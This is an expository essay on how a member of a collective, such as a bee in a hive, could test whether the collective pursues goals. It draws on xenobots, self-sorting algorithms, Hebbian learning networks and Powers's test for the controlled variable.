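Biologists can now build living collectives that have no ancestors of their own kind. Xenobots are clumps of cells from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. In the simplest version, researchers cut out a piece of tissue called the animal cap and leave it in water, where it becomes a ball of skin covered in cilia, small beating hairs that drive it forward. The researchers do not edit the cells' genes. A xenobot cut halfway through with a scalpel closes the wound within 15 minutes, according to the review *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*.

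In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Sam Kriegman and colleagues put a dozen balls of about 3,000 cells each into a dish with some 60,000 loose frog cells. As the balls swam, they swept loose cells into piles. Over about five days, piles of at least 50 cells grew cilia and began to swim, and if the researchers supplied more loose cells, these offspring made piles of their own. Spherical parents produced at most two rounds of offspring. The researchers then used a computer search through simulated shapes to choose a new parent, shaped like a ball with a wedge cut out of it, and this raised the maximum to four.

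Frogs reproduce by laying eggs, and no ancestor of the frogs whose cells make up xenobots gained anything by sweeping cells into piles. *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2023) presents the separate views of the four makers. In his, Levin stresses that there has never been selection for a working xenobot. He and Resnik list the piling of cells as a case of novelty, in which an agent reaches its goal in a way it has never used before.

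Levin's co-workers are more cautious. Douglas Blackiston, who built the xenobots, points out that biologists have known for decades that ciliated tissue moves. He compares the cilia to wind-up toys and says replication is a fragile process that requires the investigator to adjust several conditions carefully. Kriegman knows of no mechanism by which a xenobot as a whole could use its senses to guide its movement. Xenobots sometimes seem to take an interest in an object and examine it repeatedly, but a bundle of motors with no senses does the same when something tips it over. Levin agrees that cilia, sticky proteins and the laws of physics explain what xenobots do once someone has seen them do it, but he objects that nobody could have predicted it.

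The piles are therefore weak evidence of a goal. A xenobot that was trying to reproduce might do something different when loose cells ran short, but the process just stops. Healing is better evidence, because the xenobot returns to its old shape after a disturbance. But a drop of oil does that too, and Kriegman thinks particles sticking together blindly could account for the healing. Researchers could learn more by blocking the way a xenobot usually closes its wounds and checking whether it still closes them some other way.

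Frog embryos are unusually adaptable, so Gizem Gumuskaya and colleagues repeated the experiment with cells from adult human airways in *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*. Each "anthrobot" grows from a single cell in a gel for two weeks. The researchers then move it to a thinner liquid, where its cilia turn outwards. Anthrobots are 30 to 500 micrometres across and swim at 5 to 50 micrometres per second. The donors' cells had spent four to eight decades in the flat lining of a windpipe. When the researchers scratched a sheet of human nerve cells and added anthrobots, the nerve cells grew back across the gap.

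Airway cells don't normally swim or mend nerves. But their cilia already beat to move mucus, and the experimenters chose the liquid that turned the cilia outwards. The regrowth shows that anthrobots affect nerve cells. To show that repair is a goal, researchers would have to find that anthrobots seek out damage, or that they return to a scratch when someone reopens it.

### Numbers that sort themselves

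When living cells show a surprising ability, evolution could always have supplied it indirectly. Taining Zhang, Adam Goldstein and Levin tried to rule this out by using no cells in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (2024). A sorting algorithm is a procedure for putting a list of numbers in order, and normally one central program moves the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number its own rule, such as swapping places with the number on its left if that number is larger. The lists still ended up in order. When some of the numbers could not carry out their moves, the lists ended up with fewer errors than under a central program.

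They also ran sorts in which some numbers moved by one rule and the rest by another. At the start, about half of neighbouring pairs shared a rule, as expected by chance. This rose to roughly 70 per cent part-way through the sort, then fell again as the list came into order. Nobody had programmed this clustering, since no step in the code checks which rule a neighbour follows.

The clusters in the sorting experiment may be a by-product, like a traffic jam, which also forms without anyone programming it. Numbers that follow the quicker rule may reach their part of the list early and leave the slower ones behind together. Bongard and Levin (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, suggest a useful way to separate by-products from extra functions. They discuss materials that carry out several computations at once, and count a result as a computation only if the material evolved to produce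 it or someone could design it to, and if other parts or devices can read it. They exclude the many frequencies at which any object vibrates when struck. In the sorting experiment, no number detects the clusters or restores them after a disturbance, so the clusters look more like those vibrations.

Zhang and colleagues also describe "delayed gratification", in which a list becomes less orderly for a while and then more orderly than before. With some rules this happened more when more numbers were stuck, which they take as a sign that the list was working around an obstacle. But some of the effect can come from how order is measured. In the list 2 4 1 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in the right order (2 4 and 1 3). Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2 1 4 3, with only one such pair. Two more swaps give 1 2 4 3 and then 1 2 3 4, so the score dips before it rises, running 2, 1, 2, 3.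 If one instead counts every pair in the wrong order, whether or not the numbers are neighbours, the total runs 3, 2, 1, 0, so each swap brings the list closer to order.

### Borrowed abilities, designers and survival

The members' own abilities explain much of what these new collectives do. A xenobot's cells supply its cilia, and the bees in a package can already shiver. This doesn't settle whether a resulting goal belongs to the whole. Watson and Levin (2023) argue in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development* that an intelligence belongs to a collective only if it arises from the relationships between the members and not from their cleverness. One way to check is to keep the members and change the relationships. For example, a thousand bees in separate boxes can all shiver, but they can't keep a comb of brood warm.

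If a system has a designer, the designer is the obvious source of its goals, as with the thermostat. The search program that found the wedge-shaped xenobot was set up to find shapes that replicate. Designers can also create goals by accident. If a manager rewards staff for the number of calls they make, the firm may keep that number steady through disruptions while its sales go up and down.

Collectives that never reproduce can still differ in how long they last. Suppose that 100 firms out of 1,000 keep their cash reserves steady, and that 2 per cent of these fail each year, compared with 10 per cent of the others. After 20 years, about 67 of the steady firms and 109 of the others will remain, so the steady share will have risen from 10 to 38 per cent without anyone necessarily intending it. But survival alone can only favour firms that were steady from the start, and cannot build up an ability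 over generations, as natural selection does when offspring inherit small improvements. It also requires many collectives, unless one counts the fact that observers could exist only on a planet that stayed habitable.

### How changing connections could produce a goal

A single collective that never reproduces could still improve by learning. Brains learn mainly by changing the connections between nerve cells, and Watson, Mills and Buckley, in *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components*, asked whether a network of selfish agents might do the same without any agent intending it. Each agent *i* chooses one of two behaviours, *s*ᵢ = +1 or −1. A number *w*ᵢⱼ describes its connection to agent *j*, and is positive if the two gain by matching and negative if they gain by differing. The agent's payoff is

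*u*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ

Each agent switches whenever this raises its own payoff, until nobody wants to switch. The agents can also slowly change their connections, and they do this selfishly too. If *i* and *j* are behaving alike, *i* gains at once by raising *w*ᵢⱼ, and if they differ, it gains by lowering it. Each connection therefore changes by

Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = *r* × *s*ᵢ × *s*ⱼ

where *r* is a small step. This is Hebb's rule, a standard model of learning in the brain, often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together".

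Suppose a network of six shops has three on each of two streets, and every shopkeeper closes on either Monday or Tuesday. The connection between two shops is 1 if they are on the same street and 0.1 if they are on different streets. Each shopkeeper gains the value of the connection for every other shop that closes on the same day, and loses it for every shop that closes on the other day. If all six close on the same day, each gets 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.3. If the streets close on different days, each gets 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. A shopkeeper who then switched alone would get −1.7, so the streets stay on different days, although everyone would be better off if they agreed.

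Now suppose a flood occasionally scrambles everyone's closing day. Afterwards, the shopkeepers take turns in random order and switch whenever that benefits them. Across all possible starting points, the streets end up in agreement seven times in eight and deadlocked once in eight. Agreement is more common because some streets start out split two to one. A shopkeeper in the majority on such a street has one neighbour who agrees and one who disagrees, so their influences cancel and the weak ties to the other street determine the shopkeeper's choice.

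After each flood, when the shops have settled down, every shopkeeper adjusts each connection by 0.02. Connections within a street are already at the maximum of 1. Those between the streets rise by 0.02 after an agreement and fall by 0.02 after a deadlock, so they gain on average

(7/8) × 0.02 − (1/8) × 0.02 = 0.015

per flood. A deadlock can last only while a shopkeeper's two neighbours outweigh the three shops on the other street, which means while 2 > 3*w*. The connections reach this limit of 2/3 after about (0.667 − 0.1) / 0.015 ≈ 38 floods. From then on, the streets agree after every flood, whatever the starting point. Measured by the original connections, the total payoff is then always 6 × 2.3 = 13.8, whereas a deadlock would have given 6 × 1.7 = 10.2.

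The floods are needed because without them the shops would settle once and stay there. The learning also has to be slow. With steps of 0.2, a deadlock after the first flood would change the connections between the streets from 0.1 to −0.1, and the shops would then learn to disagree. With steps of 0.02, deadlocks would have to outnumber agreements by five before the connections fell to zero. The chance of that ever happening is about (1/7)⁵, or one in 17,000.

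Watson and colleagues tested a harder case with 100 agents in 20 groups of five. Each group could settle in either of two ways, so the network had about a million stable arrangements. Only two were the best possible. The network needed about 1,010 disturbances on average to reach one of these two when its connections were fixed, and about 76 when they changed slowly. The share of disturbances that ended in a best arrangement rose from 0.08 per cent to 95.8 per cent.

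The shopkeepers could improve by repeating what usually happened, but this network became more likely to find the best arrangement before ever reaching it. After one disturbance the first group might match the second, and after another the second might match the third. Both matches leave traces in the connections, so the network can later combine them into an arrangement it has never been in. Watson and colleagues call this generalisation.

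The agents in Watson and colleagues' model can have conflicting interests. If A benefits from matching B, B from matching C, and C from differing from A, at least one of them will go without its benefit. But the model assumes that every connection is equally strong in both directions, so a change that helps one agent through a shared connection also helps the other. This excludes relationships like that of a fox and a rabbit, where what helps one can harm the other. Watson and colleagues expect some improvement in less symmetrical networks, but they did not test this.

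### Springs that learn

The shopkeepers at least have preferences. Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, removed even these by simulating weights joined by springs. A spring pulls or pushes with a force proportional to *x* − *l*, where *x* is its present length and *l* is the length at which it would rest. Real springs give way slightly under strain, so the resting length slowly creeps towards the present one:

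d*l*/d*t* = *c* × (*x* − *l*)

with *c* small. The weights move quickly to reduce the strain in the springs, and the springs change slowly to reduce it further. Now and then a shock scatters the weights.

With 15 weights, the network at first settled into many different arrangements. After the springs had crept for a while in one of them, more than 98 per cent of starting points led back to it, which shows only a form of memory. With 300 weights and repeated shocks, the network began to settle into arrangements with less strain than any the original network had reached from the same starting points. Because creep itself reduces the strain in the springs, Buckley and colleagues transferred each arrangement to a copy of the network with the original springs and let it settle before measuring the strain. In eight of ten runs, the lowest strain was more than three standard deviations below the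 original average.

In another version, strong springs that never gave way represented an outside problem, and weak springs that gave way represented a system adapting to it. Again, eight of ten runs exceeded three standard deviations. A related conference paper, *Natural Induction: Conditions for spontaneous adaptation in dynamical systems*, reports the same kind of improvement in simulations of a social network and an ecological community.

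Buckley and colleagues conclude that a natural process other than natural selection can produce adaptation, by which they mean getting better at solving a problem with experience. If natural induction works, the biosphere could be adapted even though it doesn't belong to a population of competing biospheres, which biologists often give as a reason it can't be. They name the biosphere among the networks where natural induction might apply, but they don't claim that the right conditions are common. The connections must give way slowly, and the shocks must be frequent enough to move the network through a range of arrangements but rare enough to let it settle after each one. The problem must also have a structure that the connections can capture. The problems they used consisted of pairwise constraints, which suit a network of pairwise springs, and they note that it is easy to construct problems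 that natural induction can't solve.

A network that has learned in this way is still like the ball in a bowl, because it doesn't compare its state with a target or try another method when one fails, but its own past has shaped the bowl. Its connections store the preferred arrangement, so changing them would change where the network settles. Learning explains how a collective could acquire a preferred state that no member or designer chose, though more would have to happen before the collective defended that state in several ways. It also suggests an unusual candidate goal, an arrangement that reduces conflict among the members even if it does nothing for the survival of the whole.

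### Levin's space of patterns

Levin thinks that none of this fully explains where new abilities come from. In the interview *A Cure For Mind-Blindness*, he proposes that evolution and engineers draw on patterns that already exist in a "Platonic space", named after Plato's view that perfect forms exist apart from physical things. One of his examples is the Galton board, in which marbles fall through rows of nails and always pile up in a bell-shaped curve, although the curve isn't found in the wood, the nails or the marbles. In another, evolution needs a particular triangle, and once it has found two of the angles, the third is already determined. Likewise, once cells have pores that open and close with voltage, they have something like transistors, and the rules of logic come without further evolution.

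Many mathematicians believe they discover mathematical facts rather than invent them. Levin goes further and holds that the space of these facts also contains goals and ways of behaving. He thinks most of the patterns in this space can change, and that they can appear in the physical world through a suitable body. He cites xenobots and anthrobots as part of his evidence. Nothing selected them for being good at what they do, so he asks when the computation needed to create them was done. He calls his answer preliminary and says that "almost everyone hates" this part of it.

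The examples have more ordinary explanations. A marble bounces left or right at each of ten rows of nails, so it has 1,024 equally likely routes. The middle slot is reached by 252 of them and each end slot by only one. The curve follows from the number of routes to each slot, so it doesn't have to be stored anywhere. The marbles don't pursue the curve either. If the nails wear down until marbles bounce right 60 per cent of the time, the peak moves one slot to the right and nothing brings it back. The triangle's free angle depends on the surface it lies on. On a globe, a triangle can have right angles at the North Pole and at two points on the equator, and two of its angles don't determine the third.

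The proposal also faces a problem that the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised about mathematics in 1973. If mathematical objects exist outside space and time, it is hard to see how anyone could know about them, and just as hard to see how they could influence a cell. Levin might reply, correctly, that mathematics constrains the world without exerting force on it. For example, nobody can arrange seven marbles in two equal rows. But that constraint applies to all marbles everywhere, so it can't explain why one collective pursues a goal while another made of similar parts does not.

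Selection did favor cilia, cells that stick together and wounds that close. Such traits can have uses they were not selected for, just as a coin can turn a screw though no mint designed it to. Levin would probably say that these extra uses are what he means. The disagreement is then over whether it adds anything to say that they come from a space of patterns, and this could be tested. In *Biological Robots*, Levin invites readers to register predictions of what cells will do in new situations. Someone with even a rough map of the space should predict better than people who rely on cell biology and physics alone. Without such a success, a member has no reason to treat the space as a separate source of goals, though she can still use ordinary mathematics and physics to learn which states many different systems tend to fall into.

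### Where a member should start

A member with no history to go on can use the possible sources to draw up a list of candidates.

| Possible source | What the collective might maintain or seek | What a member could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Members' evolved abilities | Whatever members regulated in their old surroundings | The same behaviour in members that live elsewhere |
| A designer | What the designer wanted or rewarded | Records, or controls that members can't reach |
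| Survival of some collectives | Conditions without which such collectives fail | Failed collectives that lacked them |
| Changing connections | Arrangements that reduce conflict among members | Slowly changing ties and better outcomes after repeated shocks |
| Mathematics and physics | States that many starting points lead to | The same outcome in lifeless systems |

She can also use the sources to estimate, before running any tests, how likely the system is to have a goal. Suppose she gives the members' abilities a 20 per cent chance of having produced regulation of some variable, and survival and learning 5 per cent each. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the three has done so is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 28 per cent. If selection among whole collectives had also been at work, with an 80 per cent chance of having produced such regulation, the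 probability would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but a missing history should lower her estimate without reducing it to zero.

She also has to spread this smaller probability over more candidates. Suppose the collective regulates at most one variable and all candidates are equally likely. An evolutionary history might narrow the search to five variables, each with a probability of about 17 per cent. Without a history, she might have 40 candidates, each with a probability of 0.7 per cent.

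This affects how much weight the bee should give a positive test. Her test has 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent rate of false alarms, so a positive result is 16 times as likely if the correction is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, one positive result would raise the probability that the correction is real from 17 to 77 per cent for a variable on the short list. For a variable on the long list, it would raise the probability only from 0.7 to about 10 per cent, so the result would still probably be a false alarm. A second, independent positive test would raise that to about 64 per cent.

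## Disturbing a variable and watching for correction

So far the bee has investigated only temperature, and her only evidence has been that disturbing it changes it less than expected. William Powers, who applied control engineering to psychology, devised a fuller procedure for someone who can only guess what a system is controlling. He called it the test for the controlled variable.

### Powers's test

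Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, set out the test in nine steps for readers of a home-computing magazine. In slightly condensed form, the investigator should:

1. Guess a variable that the system may be controlling.
2. Predict how far a disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the change.
3. Apply disturbances of several sizes and in different directions.
4. Compare the actual shifts with the predicted ones, and drop the guess if they are about the same.
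5. If the actual shifts are much smaller, find out what opposes them.
6. Find what the system uses to sense the variable, and block it. The opposition should stop.
7. If it doesn't stop, that was the wrong sensor, so look for another.

Powers's example is a life-size statue that hardly tilts when someone pushes it. If an iron rod behind the statue is holding it up, the prediction was wrong and there is no control system. Suppose instead that motors tilt the base just enough to cancel each push. The investigator guesses that the system senses the statue's angle, finds a photocell nearby and covers it. This turns on the floodlights, but the statue still resists. The real sensors are four strain gauges in the base, which measure where the statue's weight rests. When the investigator disconnects them, the statue tilts. The system was controlling the position of the load on the base, which kept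 the statue upright.

Pushing alone would hardly have revealed this, because a push that tilts the statue also shifts its load. Looking for a sensor did reveal it, and Powers holds that an investigator who can't find one hasn't proved that a control system exists. A bee would struggle to meet this standard, because thousands of workers carry the sensors. A beekeeper could try to deceive some of the workers by warming those over one patch of comb but not the brood beneath. If these workers began to fan and let the brood get too cold, they would be responding to the heat they felt, which an iron rod can't do.

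### Two measures of control

Richard Marken, a psychologist who developed Powers's methods, gives a simple measure in *Nature of Control* (Marken, 2014), an online exercise in which a person uses a mouse to keep a drifting cursor under a target. Using variance as the measure of variation,

stability = *V*exp / *V*obs

where *V*exp is the variance the variable would have had if the person had done nothing, and *V*obs is the variance it actually had. A value of 1 means no control, and a value far above 1 means good control.

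Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, used a related measure, the stability factor:

*S* = 1 − √(*V*exp / *V*obs)

Here *V*exp is the variance expected if the system's actions were unrelated to the disturbances. It is the sum of the variances that the actions and the disturbances would each cause separately. *S* is zero if there is no control, negative if the actions steady the variable, and positive if they make it less steady.

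Suppose a hive's brood temperature would have a standard deviation of 5 °C from the weather alone. With a loop gain of 9, the bees' heating and cooling offset nine-tenths of this variation, so their effect has a standard deviation of 4.5 °C and the actual temperature has one of 0.5 °C. Marken's stability is 5² / 0.5² = 100. For Powers's measure, *V*exp is 5² + 4.5² = 45.25 and *V*obs is 0.25, so *S* = 1 − √181 ≈ −12.5.

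Neither measure requires the investigator to know the target value, whereas the average error does. Marken shows this advantage by inviting people to keep the cursor about an inch to the right of the target. Their error is then about 100 pixels, which looks like poor control, but their stability is still high. In the same way, a beekeeper who wrongly believed that brood should be at 37 °C would measure an error of 2 °C all summer, even though the colony held 35 °C almost perfectly.

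People can choose a goal and report it, so an experimenter can check whether the test finds the right one. In one of Powers's experiments, the subject saw four cursors, each drifting under its own hidden disturbance. A single handle moved all four, two in one direction and two in the other. The subject picked one cursor and tried to hold it still. For that cursor, *S* was typically between −4 and −9. For the others, it ranged from −1 to +1 in short runs and came close to zero in runs of ten minutes, so a slightly negative value in a short run is weak evidence of control. When someone covered the chosen cursor with cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

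Subjects could also keep two cursors level with each other while both wandered up and down the screen. An investigator who measured each cursor separately would have found no control, because the controlled variable was the distance between them. Similarly, a bee who measured only stored honey could miss a colony goal that concerned, for example, the ratio of brood to honey.

### Temperature or air flow?

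A wrong guess can pass the test at first. On a hot day, worker bees fan their wings to draw air through the nest, and a beekeeper might guess that the colony is trying to keep the air flow steady. Suppose the colony really regulates temperature, with a loop gain of 9, and the bees are drawing in 20 litres of outside air per minute, with each litre per minute cooling the brood by 0.2 °C. The beekeeper tries four disturbances and records how far each variable moves from its starting value. The figures are invented, but they follow from these assumptions.

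| Disturbance | Temperature: expected shift (°C) | Temperature: observed shift (°C) | Air flow: expected shift (litres/min) | Air flow: observed shift (litres/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric fan adds 10 litres/min of outside air | −2.0 | −0.2 | +10 | +1 |
| Same fan, with moist air at 35 °C | 0 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Heater that moves no air | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0 | +13.5 |
| Cold pack that moves no air | −5.0 | −0.5 | 0 | −20 |

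The result of the first disturbance fits the beekeeper's guess, but it also fits another explanation. On its own, the electric fan would have raised the air flow by 10 litres per minute, but the flow rose by only 1 because the bees fanned less. The fan would also have cooled the brood by 2 °C, and the bees could have been responding to that instead.

The second disturbance separates them. The bees now let the flow rise by the full 10 litres, because air at 35 °C doesn't cool the brood. With the heater, they increase the flow by 13.5 litres although nothing has disturbed it directly, because they need 2.7 °C of extra cooling and each litre provides 0.2 °C. With the cold pack, they stop fanning, but this removes only 4 °C of cooling, so they offset the remaining 0.5 °C by shivering.

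The colony therefore varies air flow to keep temperature steady. Temperature could still be a stand-in for something else, as the statue's angle was. For example, the workers might be regulating their own body temperature, which the beekeeper could check by finding a way to warm them without warming the brood.

The air-flow figures are also weaker evidence about the bees than they seem. If the outside air were warmer, so that each litre cooled the brood by only 0.1 °C, the bees would have to fan nearly twice as much to offset the same heater. An observer might wrongly conclude that they had become more sensitive to heat. Powers calls this a behavioural illusion. When control is good, the relationship between a disturbance and the response depends mostly on how the action affects the variable, which the surroundings determine.

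### Why watching is not enough

A member can't replace these tests with careful records and a search for correlations, because a control system hides the relationships it would be looking for. In 2003, the economist Milton Friedman explained why by comparing the US Federal Reserve to a thermostat. If a central bank changes the money supply to offset every change in how quickly people spend, it can keep prices steady, and the records will then show little connection between money and prices.

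The same thing happens in a heated house. Suppose that without the furnace the house would be as cold as the air outside, and the thermostat is set to 20 °C.

| Day | Outdoors (°C) | Warming by furnace (°C) | Indoors (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 15.9 | 19.9 |
| Wednesday | 8 | 11.9 | 19.9 |
| Thursday | 12 | 8.1 | 20.1 |

A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and zero means no straight-line relationship. In this table, indoor temperature has a correlation of exactly zero with outdoor temperature and 0.02 with the furnace's heat. The correlation between outdoor temperature and the furnace's heat is almost −1. Someone who saw only these figures could conclude that the furnace burns fuel in cold weather but has no effect on the house, and that the owner should turn it off.

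More records would not correct this mistake. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) simulated a control system that kept adjusting its output as long as any error remained. Over a million time steps, the controlled variable had a correlation of 0.002 with the system's action and 0.043 with the disturbance, both too small to distinguish from zero in these runs. The correlation between the disturbance and the action was −0.999, although the disturbance could affect the action only through the variable. Many statistical methods for finding causes assume that causally connected variables will normally be correlated, and control systems violate this assumption.

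People behave like the simulation. Powers reports a typical correlation of about 0.1 between the position of a controlled cursor and the subject's handle, and one with a magnitude of 0.995 between the handle and the disturbance, even though subjects could see only the cursor.

A weaker control system cancels less of each disturbance. With a loop gain of 9, a tenth of the disturbance remains, so the brood's temperature still follows the weather slightly. If the weather alone would vary the temperature by 2 °C, the bees reduce this to 0.2 °C. With 0.5 °C of unrelated noise, the correlation between weather and brood temperature is 0.37, compared with 0.97 in abandoned comb with the same noise. A bee who compared the two would have good evidence that living colonies differ from empty comb, but she would need measurements from both.

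Passive records can still suggest what to test. A variable is a good candidate if it stays steady while something else changes with the weather, as a house's temperature does while the fuel bill rises and falls. But to find out whether the furnace keeps the house warm, someone has to turn it off on a cold night.

### Blocking the usual means

A system might have only one way to correct a disturbance. Levin and Resnik follow the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means, which suggests a harder test. The investigator disturbs the variable, blocks whatever usually corrects it, and checks whether the system still reaches the same state another way.

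In the hive, the beekeeper could turn on the heater and fit a baffle so that the bees' fanning no longer draws in air. If the bees had no other way to cool the nest, the brood would warm by the full 3 °C. But honeybees can also spread water on the comb and let it evaporate. If the temperature rose at first and then settled only 0.5 °C above normal as workers brought in water, the colony would have passed the test. The beekeeper should still count the water carriers, because water evaporates faster from hotter comb even if the bees do nothing more.

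In newts, several cells normally cooperate to form the wall of each small tube in the kidney. When the cells are abnormally large, fewer of them make a tube of the usual size. According to *Bioelectric networks*, when the cells are truly huge, a single cell bends around itself to produce the same result. The bending of one cell's internal skeleton replaces cooperation between cells, without any outside instruction about cell size. But the experiment changed cell size from the start of development and did not disturb a finished tube, so it shows more clearly that newts can reach the same structure by different means than that they correct departures from it.

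The best-known evidence of correction comes from tadpoles. Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin (2012) caused facial defects in embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis* and followed the tadpoles as they grew. They compared the arrangement of matching landmarks on each face, a technique called geometric morphometrics. During the first few months of tadpole life, the abnormal jaws and branchial arches, which support the gills, became more normal in shape and relative position. Displaced structures also moved in significantly different ways from the same structures in normal animals.

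That difference in movement matters more than the normal-looking result. Suppose an organ usually moves 2 mm forward as the face grows, and an experimenter's treatment makes it start 1 mm too far back. If it moved its usual 2 mm, it would end up 1 mm too far back. To reach its normal place it has to move 3 mm, and an organ that started 1 mm too far forward has to move only 1 mm. These distances are invented, but they show how fixed movements differ from movements that depend on the remaining error. *Bioelectric networks* describes the displaced organs as taking new paths and moving different distances, as needed to produce a normal frog face.

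*Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* notes that the repair takes place before metamorphosis and does not depend on thyroid hormone, which drives metamorphosis. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that metamorphosis rebuilds the whole face whatever its condition. The paper also notes that earlier research left unclear how the animals detect a defect, so the sensor, which Powers insisted on finding, had still not been identified. The static defects in the paper's title suggest that the repair also has limits.

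The tadpole experiment is therefore strong evidence that something corrects facial anatomy, but it only partly meets the harder test, because the experimenters changed where the organs started without blocking the way they usually move. Vandenberg and colleagues suggested that each structure measures its position relative to nearby organs. If so, a normal face might result from many local corrections, with no cell or tissue comparing the whole face with a target.

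### Testing from the inside

All these experimenters stood outside the system. Levin and Resnik also have external observers in mind when they recommend experiments that disturb a system, and they name scientists, parasites and other members of the same species as examples. A part of the system can follow the same procedure, but its pushes belong to the system's ordinary activity, so it has to choose them at random, for the reasons illustrated by the shivering bee.

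A part can also use shocks that it did not cause. One bee can barely warm the brood, but a frost can push the temperature down by 5 °C in a single night. To interpret the result, the bee needs to know how much an empty nest would have cooled. Cold weather also keeps foragers at home, and their bodies warm the nest even if none of them responds to the brood's temperature. A mild, rainy day would help her separate the two effects, because the foragers also stay home but the nest needs little extra heat. If the brood warms just as much on rainy days, crowding may explain what looked like correction on the frosty night.

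A member should also watch what happens to itself. Suppose that a bee plans to shiver for ten minutes in each trial, which would warm the brood by 0.01 °C. Her neighbours push her off the comb after an average of one minute, so the brood warms by only 0.001 °C. She would expect the same shift if she shivered for the full ten minutes in a colony with a loop gain of 9. Nine-tenths of the effect is missing if she compares it with the effect of her planned push, but none is missing if she compares it with the effect of one minute's shivering.

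Both comparisons are correct. Nothing cooled the comb after she had warmed it, but something prevented her from warming it. She therefore needs to record the result of each coin toss, what she managed to do, and how the temperature changed. If she discards the interrupted trials as failures, she will lose the evidence that something was correcting her. The same applies to an employee who decides at random which customers to offer a discount and finds that her manager keeps cancelling the discounts.

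Such resistance need not come from the collective. Someone who stops in a busy corridor soon feels pressure to move because the people behind want to get past, even though the crowd has no target speed. A worker may push the shivering bee aside to reach a cell of honey, and the employee's colleagues may oppose her discounts because they would lose commission. Even if the bee's neighbours cool the comb whenever she warms it, each may only be keeping her own small patch comfortable. The same is true when a hundred bees push together, since each of them has neighbours who may respond for their own reasons. Opposition shows that something corrects the change, but it takes further work to find out whose goal the correction serves.

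### How the test can fail

A negative result can also mislead. Five common faults leave different signs.

| Fault | Sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | It resists some pushes but not others, or moves when nobody pushed it | A disturbance for which two guesses predict different results |
| Too short a wait | It is still moving at the last reading | Readings until it settles |
| Too weak a push | Noise hides the shift, or only larger pushes meet resistance | Stronger pushes |
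| Moving target | It resists sudden pushes but drifts between them | A separate analysis of each period |
| Goal already met | It resists pushes in only one direction, or shows no activity | A push the other way, or removal of outside help |

Short waits can produce false positives as well as false negatives. If the bees take half an hour to respond, a reading after ten minutes will miss their correction. But an empty nest also takes time to cool. Suppose a frost would eventually cool it by 5 °C, with a time constant of two hours. After ten minutes it has cooled by only 5 × (1 − e^(−10/120)) = 0.4 °C. An investigator who compared this with the eventual 5 °C would infer a loop gain of 5 / 0.4 − 1 = 11.5, even though the nest is empty. The investigator needs to compare the reading with the cooling predicted for the same moment.

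More trials can overcome noise, but they won't help if the system doesn't respond to small departures. Many thermostats turn on the heating only when a room is a degree too cold. A push can also be too strong. If the bees can provide at most 8 °C of cooling, a heater that would otherwise warm the brood by 12 °C will still warm it by at least 4 °C, and the colony will look much worse at regulation than it is. Abramson and Levin (2021), in *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, advise researchers who study new kinds of organism to find a suitable strength of stimulus in pilot runs before the controlled experiment. A member that doesn't know what its collective can sense should also start with pilot runs.

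A well-controlled variable can look uncontrolled if its target changes. Powers asked subjects to keep a cursor moving in a slow rhythm of their own choice, and they did so by moving the handle irregularly to cancel the disturbances. Suppose a colony holds its nest at 35 °C for a month while it raises brood, then at 25 °C for a month without brood, and the weather alone would give a temperature variance of 25 throughout. Within each month the actual variance is 0.25, so Marken's stability is 100. Over both months together the variance is 25.25, because the two targets differ, and the stability falls to 0.99. Pushing the temperature up and down on a single day would reveal the control.

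A goal that someone else has already met is easy to overlook because the system has nothing to do. A firm that wants at least £1 million in reserve may let a windfall sit in the bank, so only a loss will show that it defends the minimum. Powers gives a similar analysis of a hungry animal that has to press a lever *n* times for each pellet of food. If it wants *q* pellets per hour and the experimenter supplies *f* of them free, it should press

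*n* × (*q* − *f*)

times per hour. With 10 presses per pellet and a target of 6 pellets, it will press 60 times an hour when it gets nothing free, and 40 times when it gets 2 pellets free. With 6 free pellets it will stop. An observer who arrived then would see a rat sitting beside a lever it never touched, and could easily decide that it wasn't trying to get food. If the experimenter cut the free supply to 5 pellets, the rat should start to press again, about 10 times an hour.

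## Ruling out stability and guidance that need no goal

An investigator can miss a goal, as with the rat that never touched its lever, but can also attribute a goal to a system that has none. Many systems return to their earlier state after a disturbance for purely physical reasons, and some things stay on course only because their surroundings steer them.

### Physical equilibrium

Suppose a sealed flask contains two forms of a molecule, A and B, which keep turning into each other. An A is nine times as likely to turn into a B in the next second as a B is to turn into an A, so the mixture settles with nine B's for every A. A real flask would hold vastly more molecules, but say that this one holds 100 A's and 900 B's, and that a chemist adds another 100 A's. For a while more A's turn into B's than the reverse, until there are 110 A's and 990 B's. The number of A's has risen by 10 instead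 of 100, which is what the formula gives for a loop gain of 9:

100 / (1 + 9) = 10

By this measure the flask corrects a disturbance as well as the hive does. But nothing in the flask counts molecules or compares the count with a target. When there are more A's, more of them turn into B's, just as a marble rolls back after someone pushes it up the side of a bowl.

One way to tell the hive from the flask is to cut off the energy supply. Bees burn honey to heat the brood, so the brood cools when the colony runs out of food. The flask needs no fuel and would resist the chemist's changes equally well after a century on a shelf. But having an energy supply doesn't show that a system is controlling anything, since a river and a candle flame have one too.

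Powers insisted on finding a sensor, which is better evidence of a goal than stability alone. A lit match under a thermostat can turn off the heating in a cold house because the thermostat responds to the temperature at its sensor. A marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl has no sensor to fool.

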